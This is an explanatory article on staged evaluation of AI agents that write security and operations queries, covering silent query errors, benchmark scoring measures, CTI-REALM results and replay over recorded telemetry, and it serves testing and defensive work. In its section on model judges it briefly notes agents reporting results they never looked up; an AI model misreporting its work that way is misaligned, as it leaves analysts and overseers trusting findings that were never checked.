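# Staged evidence before AI agents run security and operational queries on live systems

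## What query-writing agents do and how a query can do harm

A query-writing agent is an AI system that turns a request or an alert into queries against a data store. Some agents only draft the query and leave a person to run it. Others run it themselves, read the results and write further queries until they have an answer. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes this process as a loop in which the system observes the current state, selects an action, executes it and reasons over the result before selecting the next. The core of the system is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code.

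Security and operations teams want agents that write queries because they are responsible for more data than anyone can read, and searching it requires specialised query languages that few people write well. But a query can run without an error and still return the wrong answer, and some queries can damage the system they run on. An organisation therefore needs evidence before it lets an agent act on a live system, and it can gather that evidence in stages, starting where a mistake does almost no harm.

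### Queries, telemetry and the teams that use them

Microsoft's *Query language basics* defines a query as a request for information from a data source, such as a database or a table. People write queries in a formal language, and the computer executes them exactly as written, including any mistakes.

In security and operations work, the data source usually holds telemetry, the logs and measurements that computers, networks and cloud services record about themselves. Even a small event can produce a detailed record. Microsoft's published sample record of one attempted sign-in to a web portal includes the time, the network address, the browser and operating system, the city with its latitude and longitude, the access policies in place and a numeric result code.

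A schema lists the tables and fields in a data store, with their names and types. Microsoft's cloud keeps such sign-ins in a table called SigninLogs, which has more than 90 fields according to Microsoft's reference. Several of them relate to whether a sign-in succeeded.

Organisations gather security telemetry in a security information and event management (SIEM) platform. *Security Information and Event Management (SIEM) Tool*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes an application that gathers security data from many components and presents it through one interface. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) adds that all SIEM platforms collect, centralise and analyse logs. The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that works with the SIEM, watching the organisation's telemetry for attacks and responding to them.

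Each platform tends to come with its own language:

- KQL (Kusto Query Language) is Microsoft's language for searching logs, and analysts use it in the company's SIEM, Sentinel, and in its Defender products.
- AQL (Ariel Query Language) searches event and network-flow data in IBM's SIEM, QRadar, as Saju and Azim (2026), in *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations*, explain.
- YARA-L is the language in which users of Google SecOps define threat patterns over log events.
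- SQL is the general language of relational databases, and it can change data as well as read it.
- PromQL belongs to Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system, and works on measurements over time such as error rates or memory use.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an analyst asks an agent which accounts had many failed sign-ins and then a success in the last day. This pattern matters because an attacker who guesses passwords produces it by trying one after another until one works.

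The agent has to find the right table, find the fields that hold the account, the time and the outcome, and decide what "many" and "then" mean. A reasonable KQL query looks like this:

```
SigninLogs
| where TimeGenerated > ago(1d)
| summarize Failures    = countif(ResultType != "0"),
            LastFailure = maxif(TimeGenerated, ResultType != "0"),
            LastSuccess = maxif(TimeGenerated, ResultType == "0")
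    by UserPrincipalName
| where Failures >= 10 and LastSuccess > LastFailure
```

The first two lines take the sign-in table and keep the last 24 hours. The `summarize` step makes one row for each account, with the number of failures and the times of the latest failure and latest success. The last line keeps accounts with ten or more failures whose latest success came after the latest failure. The query relies on `ResultType` to tell failures from successes. According to Microsoft's reference, it holds an error code, where 0 means success and any other value means failure. Microsoft's sample queries count successes and failures in much the same way.

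Even this version contains decisions that the analyst never made. The threshold of ten failures is a guess. A published rule for Windows logons, Detection Wiki's *SecurityEvent*, requires at least five failures followed by a success within an hour. A query on KQL Search, a website that collects KQL queries, looks for five failures from one network address and then a success from the same address within 30 minutes. The word "failed" is also ambiguous. Microsoft's sample record carries the code 50140, which marks an interruption by the "Keep me signed in" prompt, and the query above would count it as a failure. An analyst who cares only about guessed passwords might count code 50126 alone, which KQL Search's *Understanding Sentinel Password Spray Data With Copilot For Microsoft 365* describes as an invalid username or password. The query also misses a compromised account if its real owner mistypes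 a password after the attacker gets in, because the latest failure is then later than the latest success.

An analyst can live with most of that if the agent states its choices. The next version is much worse, and it differs only in the value it compares against:

```
SigninLogs
| where TimeGenerated > ago(1d)
| summarize Failures    = countif(ResultType != "Success"),
            LastFailure = maxif(TimeGenerated, ResultType != "Success"),
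            LastSuccess = maxif(TimeGenerated, ResultType == "Success")
    by UserPrincipalName
| where Failures >= 10 and LastSuccess > LastFailure
```

`ResultType` never takes the value "Success" in this table, but the query is still valid because it compares one piece of text with another. Every sign-in counts as a failure, `LastSuccess` stays empty for every account, and the final condition is never met. The store returns no rows and no error. An analyst, or an agent deciding on its next step, takes the empty result to mean that nobody guessed a password yesterday, although the query would have returned no rows even if somebody had.

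The mistake is easy to make. Microsoft's reference for a neighbouring table, which holds sign-ins that software makes on a user's behalf, gives the possible values of `ResultType` as Success or Failure, and its reference for an audit table has the same wording under the same field name. Reading the documentation more closely may not help, since KQL Search's *AAD Non Interactive User Sign In Logs Unexpected Authentication From Windows Azure* filters the neighbouring table on numeric codes, contrary to its reference. Checking the data settles the matter. A second query that counted the day's "Success" sign-ins would have returned zero, which can't be right for any organisation whose staff worked that day.

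Such errors occur in practice. In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) placed two doctoral researchers in a multinational company's SOC for six months, where they built an LLM tool that drafted queries for the analysts. The first version could not take in the details of the alert at hand, and its queries contained generic or invented parameter values. The researchers fixed this by adding a separate box where analysts could paste the relevant logs and a stock of example queries from the analysts' own work.

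### Three action classes

How much damage a wrong query does depends on its action class, meaning what the query can do. The three classes are one-off searches, standing detection rules, and statements that change a system or trigger a response.

The sign-in query above is a one-off search. It runs once and returns rows to whoever ran it. KQL queries only read data; Microsoft calls a Kusto query a read-only request.

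A detection rule is a query that runs continuously or on a schedule and raises an alert when it matches. The Detection Wiki rule, for example, checks the previous two hours of logons on each run. A mistake in a rule repeats at every run, and people have less chance to catch it. An analyst who gets an empty answer to a question might wonder about it, but is less likely to question a rule that raises no alerts, because a good rule is quiet on most days. Rules can also raise false alerts. Splunk, which sells another SIEM, publishes a rule that fires when a user fails to authenticate more than 20 times in ten minutes, and warns that a broken application can trigger it. Detection Wiki gives a similar warning about misconfigured service accounts, the accounts that programs use to sign in.

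The third class covers statements that delete a table, shorten how long a store keeps its logs, disable an account or disconnect a machine from the network. Many organisations connect their SIEM to a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) describes SOAR platforms as using the SIEM's data to respond to malicious activity.

The query language alone does not determine which class an agent is working in. A SQL connection that accepts `SELECT`, which reads data, also accepts `DELETE` if the account has permission. Giard notes in *Kusto Query Language Basics* that KQL queries cannot update or delete anything, but his own worked example begins by sending the same data platform the command `.drop table customers`, which removes a table. The class also depends on what a query triggers. If a SOAR platform disables an account whenever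 a certain rule fires, whoever edits that rule is deciding whose account gets disabled, so the rule belongs in the third class regardless of its text. Nie and colleagues note that an agent that summarises alerts has a different safety profile from one that changes access-control policies. They conclude from the 100 papers they reviewed that researchers have built agents that can act but have not yet built agents with bounded authority.

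It would be a mistake to treat the first class as harmless. A search can do damage in at least three ways.

A query can overload the data store. Without its second line, the sign-in query reads every sign-in the store has kept, perhaps a year or more. One such search is a nuisance, but an agent that works in a loop may issue dozens. If the detection rules run on the same store, they may run late or not at all while the store is busy.

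A query can expose data. Sign-in records show who was where, on which device and at what hour. An agent that fetches whole records when it needs only account names exposes all of that to whoever reads its answer. If the model runs on another company's servers, the records also leave the organisation. The company that Hahn and colleagues studied had confidentiality rules against this, so the researchers ran their models on the company's own infrastructure, where they had only a 16-gigabyte slice of a graphics processor.

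A query can also mislead. In their study of KQL generation, *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models*, Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out that the harm from a wrong query is asymmetric. A filter on the wrong column can return nothing and let a real threat go undetected, while an over-broad query adds to the alerts that analysts already struggle to clear.

### How queries fail

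The failures fall into six types, and they differ a good deal in how soon anyone notices.

| Failure | In the sign-in example | When somebody notices |
|---|---|---|
| The query does not run | A missing bracket | At once: the store returns an error |
| It names a field that does not exist | `Result` in place of `ResultType` | At once in KQL, but not in every language |
| It is a silent error: it runs and returns a wrong answer | "Success" in place of "0" | Only when someone checks the answer another way |
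| It costs too much | No limit on the time range | At once if the store cuts it off; otherwise when other searches slow down or the bill arrives |
| It reveals too much | Whole records, with addresses and locations | Often never, since the answer itself is right |
| It changes something | The agent disables every account on the list | Quickly if people lose access; late if the change removed records that nobody needed that week |

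Only the first two types are reliably visible at once, and the second only in some languages. In *Azure Sentinel KQL Query*, on the Auth0 forum, the user alex43 ran a failed-sign-in query over data from a different identity provider and got an error because the store could not resolve a column named `ResultType`. In PromQL, by contrast, a query for a measurement that does not exist returns an empty result with no error, so an alerting rule with a misspelt measurement name can never fire.

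An agent can often recover from a visible error by reading the message and trying again, but the retry has its own risk. Muzammil and colleagues trace one request through their system, in which a small model drafts the query and a larger one repairs it. The draft did not parse. The larger model fixed the broken line, but the repaired query filtered the right table on the wrong column. Nobody could have relied on the draft, because it would not run, whereas the repaired query looked fine. An increase in the share of queries that run is therefore weak evidence that the share of right answers has also increased.

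### What counts as a right answer

To find a silent error, a tester needs a reference answer, which is a query or result set to score the agent's output against. Muzammil and colleagues use pairs of requests and expert-written queries for this purpose. In the sign-in example, however, Detection Wiki and KQL Search offer two defensible queries for roughly the same request. Both start from five failures, but they use different time windows, and the KQL Search query also requires the failures and the success to come from the same network address, so the two could return different accounts. An agent that wrote one of them would lose marks if the reference happened to be the other.

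Testers who compare query results rather than query text mostly use two measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of returned items that are right. Recall is the share of right items that the query returned. Suppose ten accounts show the pattern, and a query returns 20 accounts, including eight of those ten. Its precision is 8/20, or 40%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%. The query that looked for "Success" has a recall of zero, and its precision is undefined because it returned nothing.

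Precision depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how often the thing searched for occurs in the data, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without it. Saju and Azim tested a system that sorts log entries into critical and non-critical, on data in which 40% of the entries were critical. They report 82.8% accuracy, with false alarms on 12% of the non-critical entries. If their test set had that same 40% share, the two figures imply a recall of 75% and a precision of about 81%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would drop to about 6% on logs in which 1% of entries are critical, so about 94 of every 100 flagged entries would be false alarms. Even 1% is probably too high for raw logs, because Saju and Azim put the output of a large organisation at millions of security events a day, and 1% of a single million is 10,000 critical events.

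### The stages of evidence

No single test can detect all six failure types. Comparing results with reference answers can catch silent errors but shows little about load on a busy data store, and testers should not run a deletion on the live system to learn what it does. The usual remedy is to test in stages, so that an agent passes the tests that need few resources and do no harm before its mistakes could hurt someone.

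1. Benchmark: does the agent write correct queries for requests whose answers the testers already know?
2. Replay: what would its queries have returned if the organisation had run them over the data it has already recorded?
3. Isolated copy: what do its queries and commands do to a test system built like the live one, from which nothing can reach the live one?
4. Shadow mode: what does the agent produce from today's live inputs, while the team records its outputs and acts on none of them?
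5. Supervised use: do its queries hold up in real work, with people who check them and can stop the agent?

To move to the next stage, an agent must meet a promotion criterion, a condition that the organisation sets in advance. In the sign-in example, a team might replay the agent on the past three months of data and require it to find every account that investigators later confirmed as compromised, while returning no more than 20 accounts on any day. The team has to write down these thresholds before it sees the results, because afterwards it could easily justify a threshold that the agent happens to have met.

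## Benchmark tests with known answers

A benchmark for query-writing agents is a fixed set of requests, each with a reference answer. The agent answers every request, and a program scores each answer and averages the scores. The test uses stored data or no data, so bad queries can't harm live systems and testers can repeat it whenever the model or its instructions change.

How much the score means depends on how the program calculates it. Published studies use very different measures, and an agent can do well on the weaker ones while many of its answers are wrong.

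### Text overlap

Suppose the request is "Which accounts had a failed sign-in in the last day?" The reference answer is this KQL query, in which `distinct` lists each account once:

```
SigninLogs | where TimeGenerated > ago(1d) | where ResultType != "0" | distinct UserPrincipalName
```

Agent A makes the mistake from the earlier sign-in example, with `"Success"` in place of `"0"`:

```
SigninLogs | where TimeGenerated > ago(1d) | where ResultType != "Success" | distinct UserPrincipalName
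```

Agent B writes a correct query in a different style:

```
SigninLogs | where ResultType != "0" and TimeGenerated > ago(1d) | summarize by UserPrincipalName
```

The easiest way to score the two is to compare their text with the reference. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many short runs of words in the agent's query also occur in the reference. The usual version takes the geometric mean of the matching shares for runs of one, two, three and four words. It lowers the score if the agent's query is shorter than the reference.

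All three queries have 14 words when split at spaces, so there is no brevity penalty. Agent A's query differs from the reference in one word. It matches on 13 of 14 single words, 11 of 13 pairs, 9 of 12 triples and 7 of 11 four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU score of (13/14 × 11/13 × 9/12 × 7/11)^(1/4), or about 0.78. Agent B's query matches on 11/14, 8/13, 6/12 and 3/11, and its score is about 0.51.

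ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both queries in the same order, with gaps allowed. For queries of equal length, the score is that sequence's length divided by the query's length. Agent A scores 13/14, or 0.93, and Agent B scores 8/14, or 0.57.

The wrong query scored much higher than the right one on both measures. Text overlap is a poor guide to correctness because changing a single word can change what a query returns, and the same query can be written in many ways.

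Saju and Azim nevertheless used these two measures in April 2026 to score SQM (Syntax Query Metadata), the part of their system that writes queries for IBM's and Google's SIEM platforms. SQM gives an LLM a list of the platform's allowed keywords and fields, excerpts from its documentation, and similar queries from a library. Compared with human-written queries, SQM's output scored 0.384 on BLEU and 0.731 on ROUGE-L, while the best of six models without this help scored 0.149 and 0.522. SQM's queries were therefore closer to what an expert would write, but the two measures don't test whether the queries find the right events.

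Saju and Azim also ran the queries on the two platforms. With SQM, 88% ran without modification, whereas nearly all the queries from the unaided models needed some editing first. The share of queries that run is a more useful measure than the BLEU score, and it doesn't rise in proportion to it. SynRAG, an earlier system they cite, had a BLEU score of 0.129 and 85% executable queries. SQM's BLEU score was three times as high, but its share of executable queries was only three percentage points higher, though the two test sets may differ. Analysts checked the logic of SQM's output, but Saju and Azim don't report how many queries they tested or what share returned the right events.

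### Valid syntax and valid schema

A parser is a program that checks whether a query follows the grammar of its language. A stricter check also looks up every table and field in the schema. Agents A and B pass both checks. Neither check needs a reference answer, so a team can apply both to any query with almost no effort.

A valid query can still check for the wrong thing. *ARuleCon* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the conversion of detection rules from one SIEM language to another. In one example, a Splunk rule counts failed logins for each network address and fires when any address has more than five. An LLM converted it into valid YARA-L but dropped the grouping by address. The new rule fires when the whole organisation has more than five failures, which would probably be all the time in a large company.

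The KQL study by Muzammil and colleagues, from December 2025, shows that a model can pass syntax checks far more often than schema checks. The team tested nine models on 230 pairs of requests and reference queries that Microsoft had published. Without schema information, the small model Qwen2.5-7B wrote valid syntax for 83% of the requests, but only 0.3% of its queries were valid against the schema. The team's best system, in which a small model drafts queries and a larger one repairs them, scored 0.987 for syntax and 0.906 for schema.

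The second figure, 90.6%, is the share of queries that were schema-valid. The study calls this "semantic" accuracy, a name taken from an earlier paper, but Muzammil and colleagues warn that a query can pass this check and still search the wrong table or apply its conditions to the wrong field.

They therefore added three measures that compare parts of the query with the reference. The table score is the share of the agent's tables that the reference also uses, and it drops to zero if the agent leaves out a table that the reference needs. The other two measures compare the columns the query filters on and the values it filters for. Both use Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. Agent A has the right table and columns. Its values are `1d` and `"Success"` where the reference has `1d` and `"0"`, so one of three distinct values is in both sets and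 the value score is 0.33.

This is the first measure that detects Agent A's mistake. But if the scorer compares values as text, an agent that wrote `24h` instead of `1d` would also get 0.33, even though its query would return exactly the right accounts.

To see whether the results carried over, the team tested the same system on 83 queries that practitioners had written against the same Microsoft tables for their own use.

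| Measure | 230 benchmark pairs | 83 independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | 0.987 | 0.964 |
| Valid schema | 0.906 | 0.831 |
| Right tables | 0.659 | 0.429 |
| Right filter columns | 0.537 | 0.267 |
| Right filter values | 0.562 | 0.100 |

On the independent queries, the syntax score barely changed, while the score for values fell by more than four-fifths. Muzammil and colleagues explain that a schema rarely contains the values an analyst searches for, such as a particular address or file hash. They call the result a critical deployment risk. The score of 0.100 shows that 0.831 can't be read as the share of right answers. It doesn't mean that 90% of the queries were wrong, though, because harmless differences also lower the score.

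The measures can move in opposite directions. When the team gave GPT-5 schema information and example queries, its schema score rose from 0.700 to 0.861, but its table score fell from 0.700 to 0.283. Part of the fall may come from extra conditions and tables that a terse reference query lacks. Anyone tracking only the schema score would have recorded an improvement and missed the fall in the table score.

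### Matching results, and matching by luck

A better test runs both queries on the same data and compares what they return. Agent B's query returns the same accounts as the reference whatever the data. For Agent A, the outcome depends on the dataset. Suppose the testers make a small table with three sign-ins from the last day:

| Account | ResultType |
|---|---|
| ana | 50126 |
| ana | 0 |
| ben | 50126 |

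The reference returns ana and ben. Agent A's query returns every account that signed in at all, which is also ana and ben. The results match only because every account in the table had at least one failed sign-in. Testers could easily build such a table by accident, since they would collect examples of failed sign-ins for this request.

Suppose 40 accounts signed in on one day and five of them had a failure. Agent A returns all 40. Its recall is 100%, because it returned all five accounts that had a failure, and its precision is 5/40, or 12.5%. Many studies combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Agent A's F1 is 0.22.

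| Measure | Agent A (wrong) | Agent B (right) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Valid syntax | Yes | Yes |
| Valid schema | Yes | Yes |
| Right filter values | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Same result on three sign-ins | Yes | Yes |
| Same result on 40 accounts | No | Yes |
| Precision on 40 accounts | 12.5% | 100% |
| Recall on 40 accounts | 100% | 100% |
| F1 on 40 accounts | 0.22 | 1.00 |

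A wrong query can also pass by luck in other ways. If the right answer is an empty list, any query that can never return anything passes. The faulty rule conversion that Xu and colleagues describe would pass on a log with a single attacker, because the count for that address would equal the count for the whole organisation. Their system checks conversions by running the old and new rules over synthetic logs, so it can only catch errors that change the results on those logs.

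Testers can guard against this by adding near misses, such as accounts with only successful sign-ins, failures with unusual codes, and sign-ins just outside the time window. They can also break the reference query on purpose and check whether it fails the test. If changing `"0"` to `"Success"` still gives a perfect score, the dataset is too small.

F1 doesn't show whether a query's errors are mostly false matches or missed results. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) describes a query that should have listed invalid sequences of messages in a log of network-address assignments. Its precision was 0.998 and its recall was 0.19, so nearly everything it returned was right, but it missed about four-fifths of the violations. Its F1 works out to about 0.32. A query with the two figures swapped would have the same F1, but about four-fifths of its results would be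 false matches. A team needs both precision and recall to judge how an agent will affect its workload.

### Human baselines and repeated runs

Luo and colleagues (May 2026) provide the clearest example of scoring by returned rows. Their system, Sieve, gives an LLM a request and sample lines from a raw log, and the LLM writes a short program that searches the whole log. The benchmark has 133 requests over five types of Linux log with 659,045 lines in total. Eighty are simple, such as finding certain lines or listing the addresses in them. The other 53 require the program to group, count or connect events, for example to find addresses with many failures in any five-minute window.

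With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the LLM, Sieve reached an average F1 of 0.973 on the simple requests and 0.905 on the complex ones. For comparison, the researchers wrote a script for each request, of the kind an analyst might write in a few minutes. The scripts averaged about 0.66 on the complex requests, so Sieve reduced the error (1 − F1) from about 0.34 to 0.10. On the simple requests, the scripts did slightly better than Sieve for four of the five log types and much worse for the fifth.

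The comparison is useful because 0.905 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same requests. However, the researchers wrote the requests, the reference answers and the human scripts, and they made the scripts quick on purpose. The result is evidence that Sieve beats a hasty script, but a practising analyst given an hour might do much better.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 0.838 on the benchmark, compared with 0.947 for Gemini in the same set-up. Every GPT-5.4 program that scored zero ran to completion but returned the wrong rows, so these failures were all silent errors.

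An LLM can write a different query each time it receives the same request, so a single run may overstate or understate how well an agent performs. Luo and colleagues repeated part of their benchmark five times and kept the sample of log lines fixed, so that only the model's randomness could change the score. Most requests got the same score every time, but about 5% switched between an F1 of zero and an F1 of one.

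An agent that gets a request right half the time has only a 1 in 32 chance of getting it right five times in a row. Repeated runs also reveal differences between agents with the same average score. An agent that always fails on the same requests is easier to manage than one whose failures change from run to run, because the team can keep those requests away from it. The five runs covered only simple requests on three log types. Luo and colleagues leave open whether results vary more on complex requests, which seems likely enough that a team should test it.

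### CTI-REALM

*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), built by Microsoft researchers, is the most complete benchmark of this kind for detection rules. An agent receives a description of an attack and has to write a rule that detects it. To do this, it has to find a relevant threat report, work out which tables contain traces of the attack and try out queries. It submits the finished rule both as a KQL query and in Sigma, a rule format that isn't tied to any one SIEM.

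To get realistic data, the researchers carried out the attacks themselves in an isolated part of Microsoft's Azure cloud and recorded the telemetry. They took the attacks from 37 public reports and detection references. The recordings cover one to three days, come from 12 log sources and include ordinary background activity. The agent works on a cleaned copy with eight tools, including one that shows a table's fields and one that runs KQL queries. It may use up to 70 messages per task.

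The main version, published in March 2026, has 50 tasks: 25 on Linux machines, 17 on AKS (Azure Kubernetes Service, which runs software packaged in containers) and eight on Azure's cloud services. Each task is worth one point, split across five checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Weight | Method of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a relevant threat report and explains the choice | 0.125 | An LLM acts as judge |
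| Identifies the attack techniques | 0.075 | Overlap with a reference list |
| Examines the right tables | 0.10 | Overlap with a reference list |
| Runs at least two successful queries | 0.05 | Yes or no |
| Writes a good rule | 0.65 | F1 for the KQL query; an LLM judges the Sigma rule |

Chakraborty and colleagues tested 16 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for how long it reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.637, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.624, and o4-mini scored lowest at 0.360. With 50 tasks, the uncertainty is large, and the 95% confidence interval for the best score runs from 0.562 to 0.712. Of the 120 pairs of configurations, 71 differed significantly, but only 34 did after correcting for multiple comparisons. They also report that GPT-5 models did better with medium than with high reasoning effort, but in all three generations the difference is smaller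 than the standard error of either score.

The best score, Claude Opus 4.6's 63.7%, combines points for the first four checkpoints with points for the rule, so it isn't the share of rules that were right. The model earned 0.266 of the 0.35 points available for the checkpoints and 0.372 of the 0.65 points for the rule, or about 57%. The ranking also changes if only the rule counts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a higher total than GPT-5.2 at medium effort because it did better on the steps before the rule, but it earned 0.337 for its rules and GPT-5.2 earned 0.346. A team that cares about the finished rule should look at the rule score first.

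Averaged over all 16 configurations, scores were 0.585 on Linux, 0.517 on AKS and 0.282 on cloud tasks. All eight cloud tasks are hard and require the agent to connect events from several log sources, while many of the Linux tasks involve a single step. The gap therefore reflects difficulty at least as much as platform. Still, an overall average hides how badly agents do at writing rules against complex cloud attacks.

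To measure how much scores varied, the researchers ran five of the configurations three times on 25 of the tasks. The ranking stayed the same, with Claude Opus 4.6 first at 0.613, but the standard deviations were between 0.196 and 0.263. Chakraborty and colleagues attributed this mainly to differences in difficulty between tasks. Because the standard deviations combine variation across tasks and runs, they don't show how often an agent's score on the same task changes. Both Claude models scored zero at least once, while GPT-5 at medium effort never scored below 0.241, so an organisation worried about total failures might prefer GPT-5 despite its lower average.

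One experiment shows how a composite score can mislead. When the researchers removed the tools for reading threat reports, the five models' total scores fell by between 0.077 and 0.150, from which the researchers conclude that the reports lead to better rules. But most of the fall came from the way the benchmark adds up points, because an agent without those tools automatically gets zero at the first checkpoint. Based on Claude Opus 4.6's result on the 50 tasks, that zero alone would lower its total by about 0.10, more than its entire fall of 0.077. Its score for rule quality, on a scale from zero to one, dropped by only 0.01. The other four models' rule quality scores dropped by between 0.02 and 0.07, so the reports helped a little.

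A further experiment gave GPT-5-Mini human-written notes with a suggested workflow and common query patterns. Its score rose from 0.371 to 0.432, which closed a third of the gap to GPT-5 at medium effort. A benchmark score thus measures the whole agent, including its instructions and tools, so a team that changes any of these has to rerun the test.

Chakraborty and colleagues note that the benchmark doesn't reproduce a SOC at full scale, so it can't test whether a query can handle real volumes of telemetry or whether a rule can detect departures from a long-term pattern. They add that it covers only Azure telemetry and KQL, so the results may not hold for other clouds or query languages.

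The scores also go out of date. By June 2026, Microsoft's blog post about the benchmark, *CTI-REALM*, included an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The post gives the top three scores as 0.624 to 0.685, which puts the new model at 0.685. The top score was 0.637 a few months earlier, and the new score is still inside that older score's confidence interval. An organisation should test the model it intends to use, since a published table probably describes an earlier one.

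### Wrong and leaked reference answers

All these scores depend on the reference answers being right. If 5% of them are wrong, a perfect agent scores 95%, and an agent that makes the same mistakes can score higher. Such errors can determine the order at the top of a ranking, where agents differ by a few points.

Luo and colleagues wrote a separate program for each log type to produce the reference answers, then sampled lines from each log and compared the program's decision on each sampled line with the request. They finished these checks before running any experiment, so the results couldn't influence them. Some requests remained ambiguous, such as one for all network errors. For these, they sorted the lines into definite matches, borderline cases and definite non-matches. They gave every query a strict score, which counts only definite matches as right, and a lenient score, which also counts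 borderline cases. On every log type the two scores differed by less than the variation between runs, so the ambiguity made little difference to their findings.

Reference answers can also be correct by their own definition but fail to separate attacks from ordinary activity. CTI-REALM uses text patterns to define the events a query should find. In one task, a row counts as correct if a command shell started one of three programs that read the clipboard, so the benchmark would count it as a successful detection even if an employee was using the program for ordinary work. A SOC therefore can't use the resulting precision to estimate how many false alarms to expect. Chakraborty and colleagues also describe F1 as calculated over the rows that the query returned, so anyone who reuses the benchmark should check that missed events lower the score.

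A high score may also reflect memory rather than skill if the public text an LLM was trained on included the benchmark's answers, a problem known as contamination. Muzammil and colleagues took their 83 independent queries from a public collection that dates from 2021. The 37 sources behind CTI-REALM are also public, although the researchers removed names of cloud resources from the logs to reduce the risk. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote rules that were almost as good without access to the reports. It may have learned the techniques in training, but the task descriptions also reveal a lot. One of them gives the command the attacker used and the way the attacker passed input to it.

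People can also leak answers by adjusting an agent to the test. Luo and colleagues developed their instructions with Gemini on a few of the benchmark's requests, and acknowledge that this may explain part of GPT-5.4's lower score. The best protection is a private set of requests. A SOC can write one from its own recent investigations, with answers its analysts have confirmed, and keep it from whoever tunes the agent.

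### When a model can act as judge

Many benchmarks use an LLM to score qualities that are hard to calculate, such as whether an agent gave good reasons for choosing a threat report. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Poteet and colleagues, 2025) compares LLM judges with fixed rules for scoring agents that query records of scientific computing. Fixed rules are transparent, but they are hard to write completely and fail on unusual cases. An LLM judge is easier to set up and can handle answers that nobody foresaw, but its reasons are opaque and it can be biased or make things up. Souza and colleagues conclude that people still need to check its scores.

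An LLM judges a query much better when it can see the relevant facts. In the KQL study, a larger model repaired a small model's drafts. When the larger model could see the schema, the share of schema-valid queries reached 0.906. When it had to rely on its own knowledge, its repairs made the queries worse, with a share of 0.537 compared with 0.753 for the small model alone with the same instructions. Repairing a query is different from scoring it, but both require the model to recognise what is wrong.

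Judges can also give high scores to answers that merely read well. Saju and Azim had several models recommend how to close security incidents, and GPT-5.1, which wasn't among the models tested, scored the recommendations from zero to ten. Llama-3.3-70B chose the right category for only 56.5% of the incidents, yet its recommendations scored 7.83. With additional evidence from SQM's queries, it chose correctly for 60.0% of them, but its score fell to 7.61.

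In CTI-REALM, the judge is GPT-5-Mini, which is also one of the 16 configurations under test and comes from the same company as 12 of the others, so it may favour answers in its own style. Security researchers reviewed a sample of its scores and found them consistent with expert assessment. Inspect Evals' *CTI-REALM*, a page in the UK AI Security Institute's public collection of model tests, explains how to replace the judge, so testers can repeat the scoring with another company's model and see whether the ranking holds. The new judge would still be instructed to assess whether a Sigma rule would "be effective in a production environment", which no model can determine from the text of the rule.

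A judge that reads only the final answer can also miss when an agent reports a result it never looked up. Elastic Security Labs' *Evaluating LLMs for SOC automation* describes a test that addresses this by recording every tool the agent used, with its inputs, then judging the results blind.

A team can reasonably rely on a model judge for questions that no program can settle, if the judge is given the reference answer, the schema and the record of what the agent did. People should first score a sample of answers themselves, including wrong answers that sound convincing. To check whether a query returned the right rows, running it on the test data and comparing the rows is cheaper and more reliable than using a model judge.

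### What a pass permits

An agent that scores well on returned rows, over several runs and on requests from the organisation's own work, is worth testing further. But an agent that answers all of 50 independent requests correctly could still have a true error rate of almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. If it wrote 200 queries a day at that error rate, about 12 would be wrong.

Benchmarks also don't measure most problems other than wrong answers, such as load on the data store and exposure of records. In its post on CTI-REALM, Microsoft therefore tells teams to keep human review before they put any result into operation.

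A pass therefore permits replay. It gives no permission to run anything on a live system, including a one-off search.

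## Replaying queries over recorded data

Replay runs a new query over the organisation's own recorded telemetry, including activity from misconfigured service accounts, noisy applications and nightly backups. Attacks are as rare in the recording as in daily work. Replay is therefore the first test that shows how many false alarms a query would cause in that organisation. It shows much less about which attacks the query would miss, because nobody has a complete list of the attacks in the recording.

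Replaying queries suits one-off searches and detection rules. It can't test statements that change a system, because the recorded events stay the same whatever the agent tries to disable or delete.

### Running a replay

Suppose a team wants to know whether an agent can write a detection rule for guessed passwords, as in the earlier sign-in example.

The team first chooses a period to replay. Two busy weeks may not be enough, because some harmless activity that sets off rules happens only at the end of a month or when the IT department replaces an application. A period with confirmed incidents is especially useful because the team knows some of the rows that the rule should return. The team needs every record from the period, since leaving out uninteresting ones changes the base rate. It exports them to a separate store so that a badly written query can't slow down the live one.

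Next, the team fixes the agent's model version and instructions, and blocks its access to every ticket, rule and report dated after the start of the period.

The agent then writes its rule, and the team runs it on the schedule the SIEM would have used. A rule that checks the previous two hours, once an hour, has to run 336 times to cover 14 days. A single run over all 14 days would give a different result, because a threshold of ten failures in two hours would become ten failures in two weeks, which many legitimate users reach. The recording also contains logs that reached the store hours after the event, so the replayed rule can match records that the live rule would have missed. If the store keeps arrival times, the team can exclude records that had not yet arrived by the time of each run.

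People then label the hits, and "right" and "wrong" are too coarse for this. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied the SOC of a US supercomputing centre and used four labels:

- A true attack compromised a system or caused damage.
- An attack attempt was malicious but failed.
- A benign trigger is an event that the rule matched correctly but that has a legitimate business explanation.
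- A false positive is harmless activity that the tool mistook for an attack.

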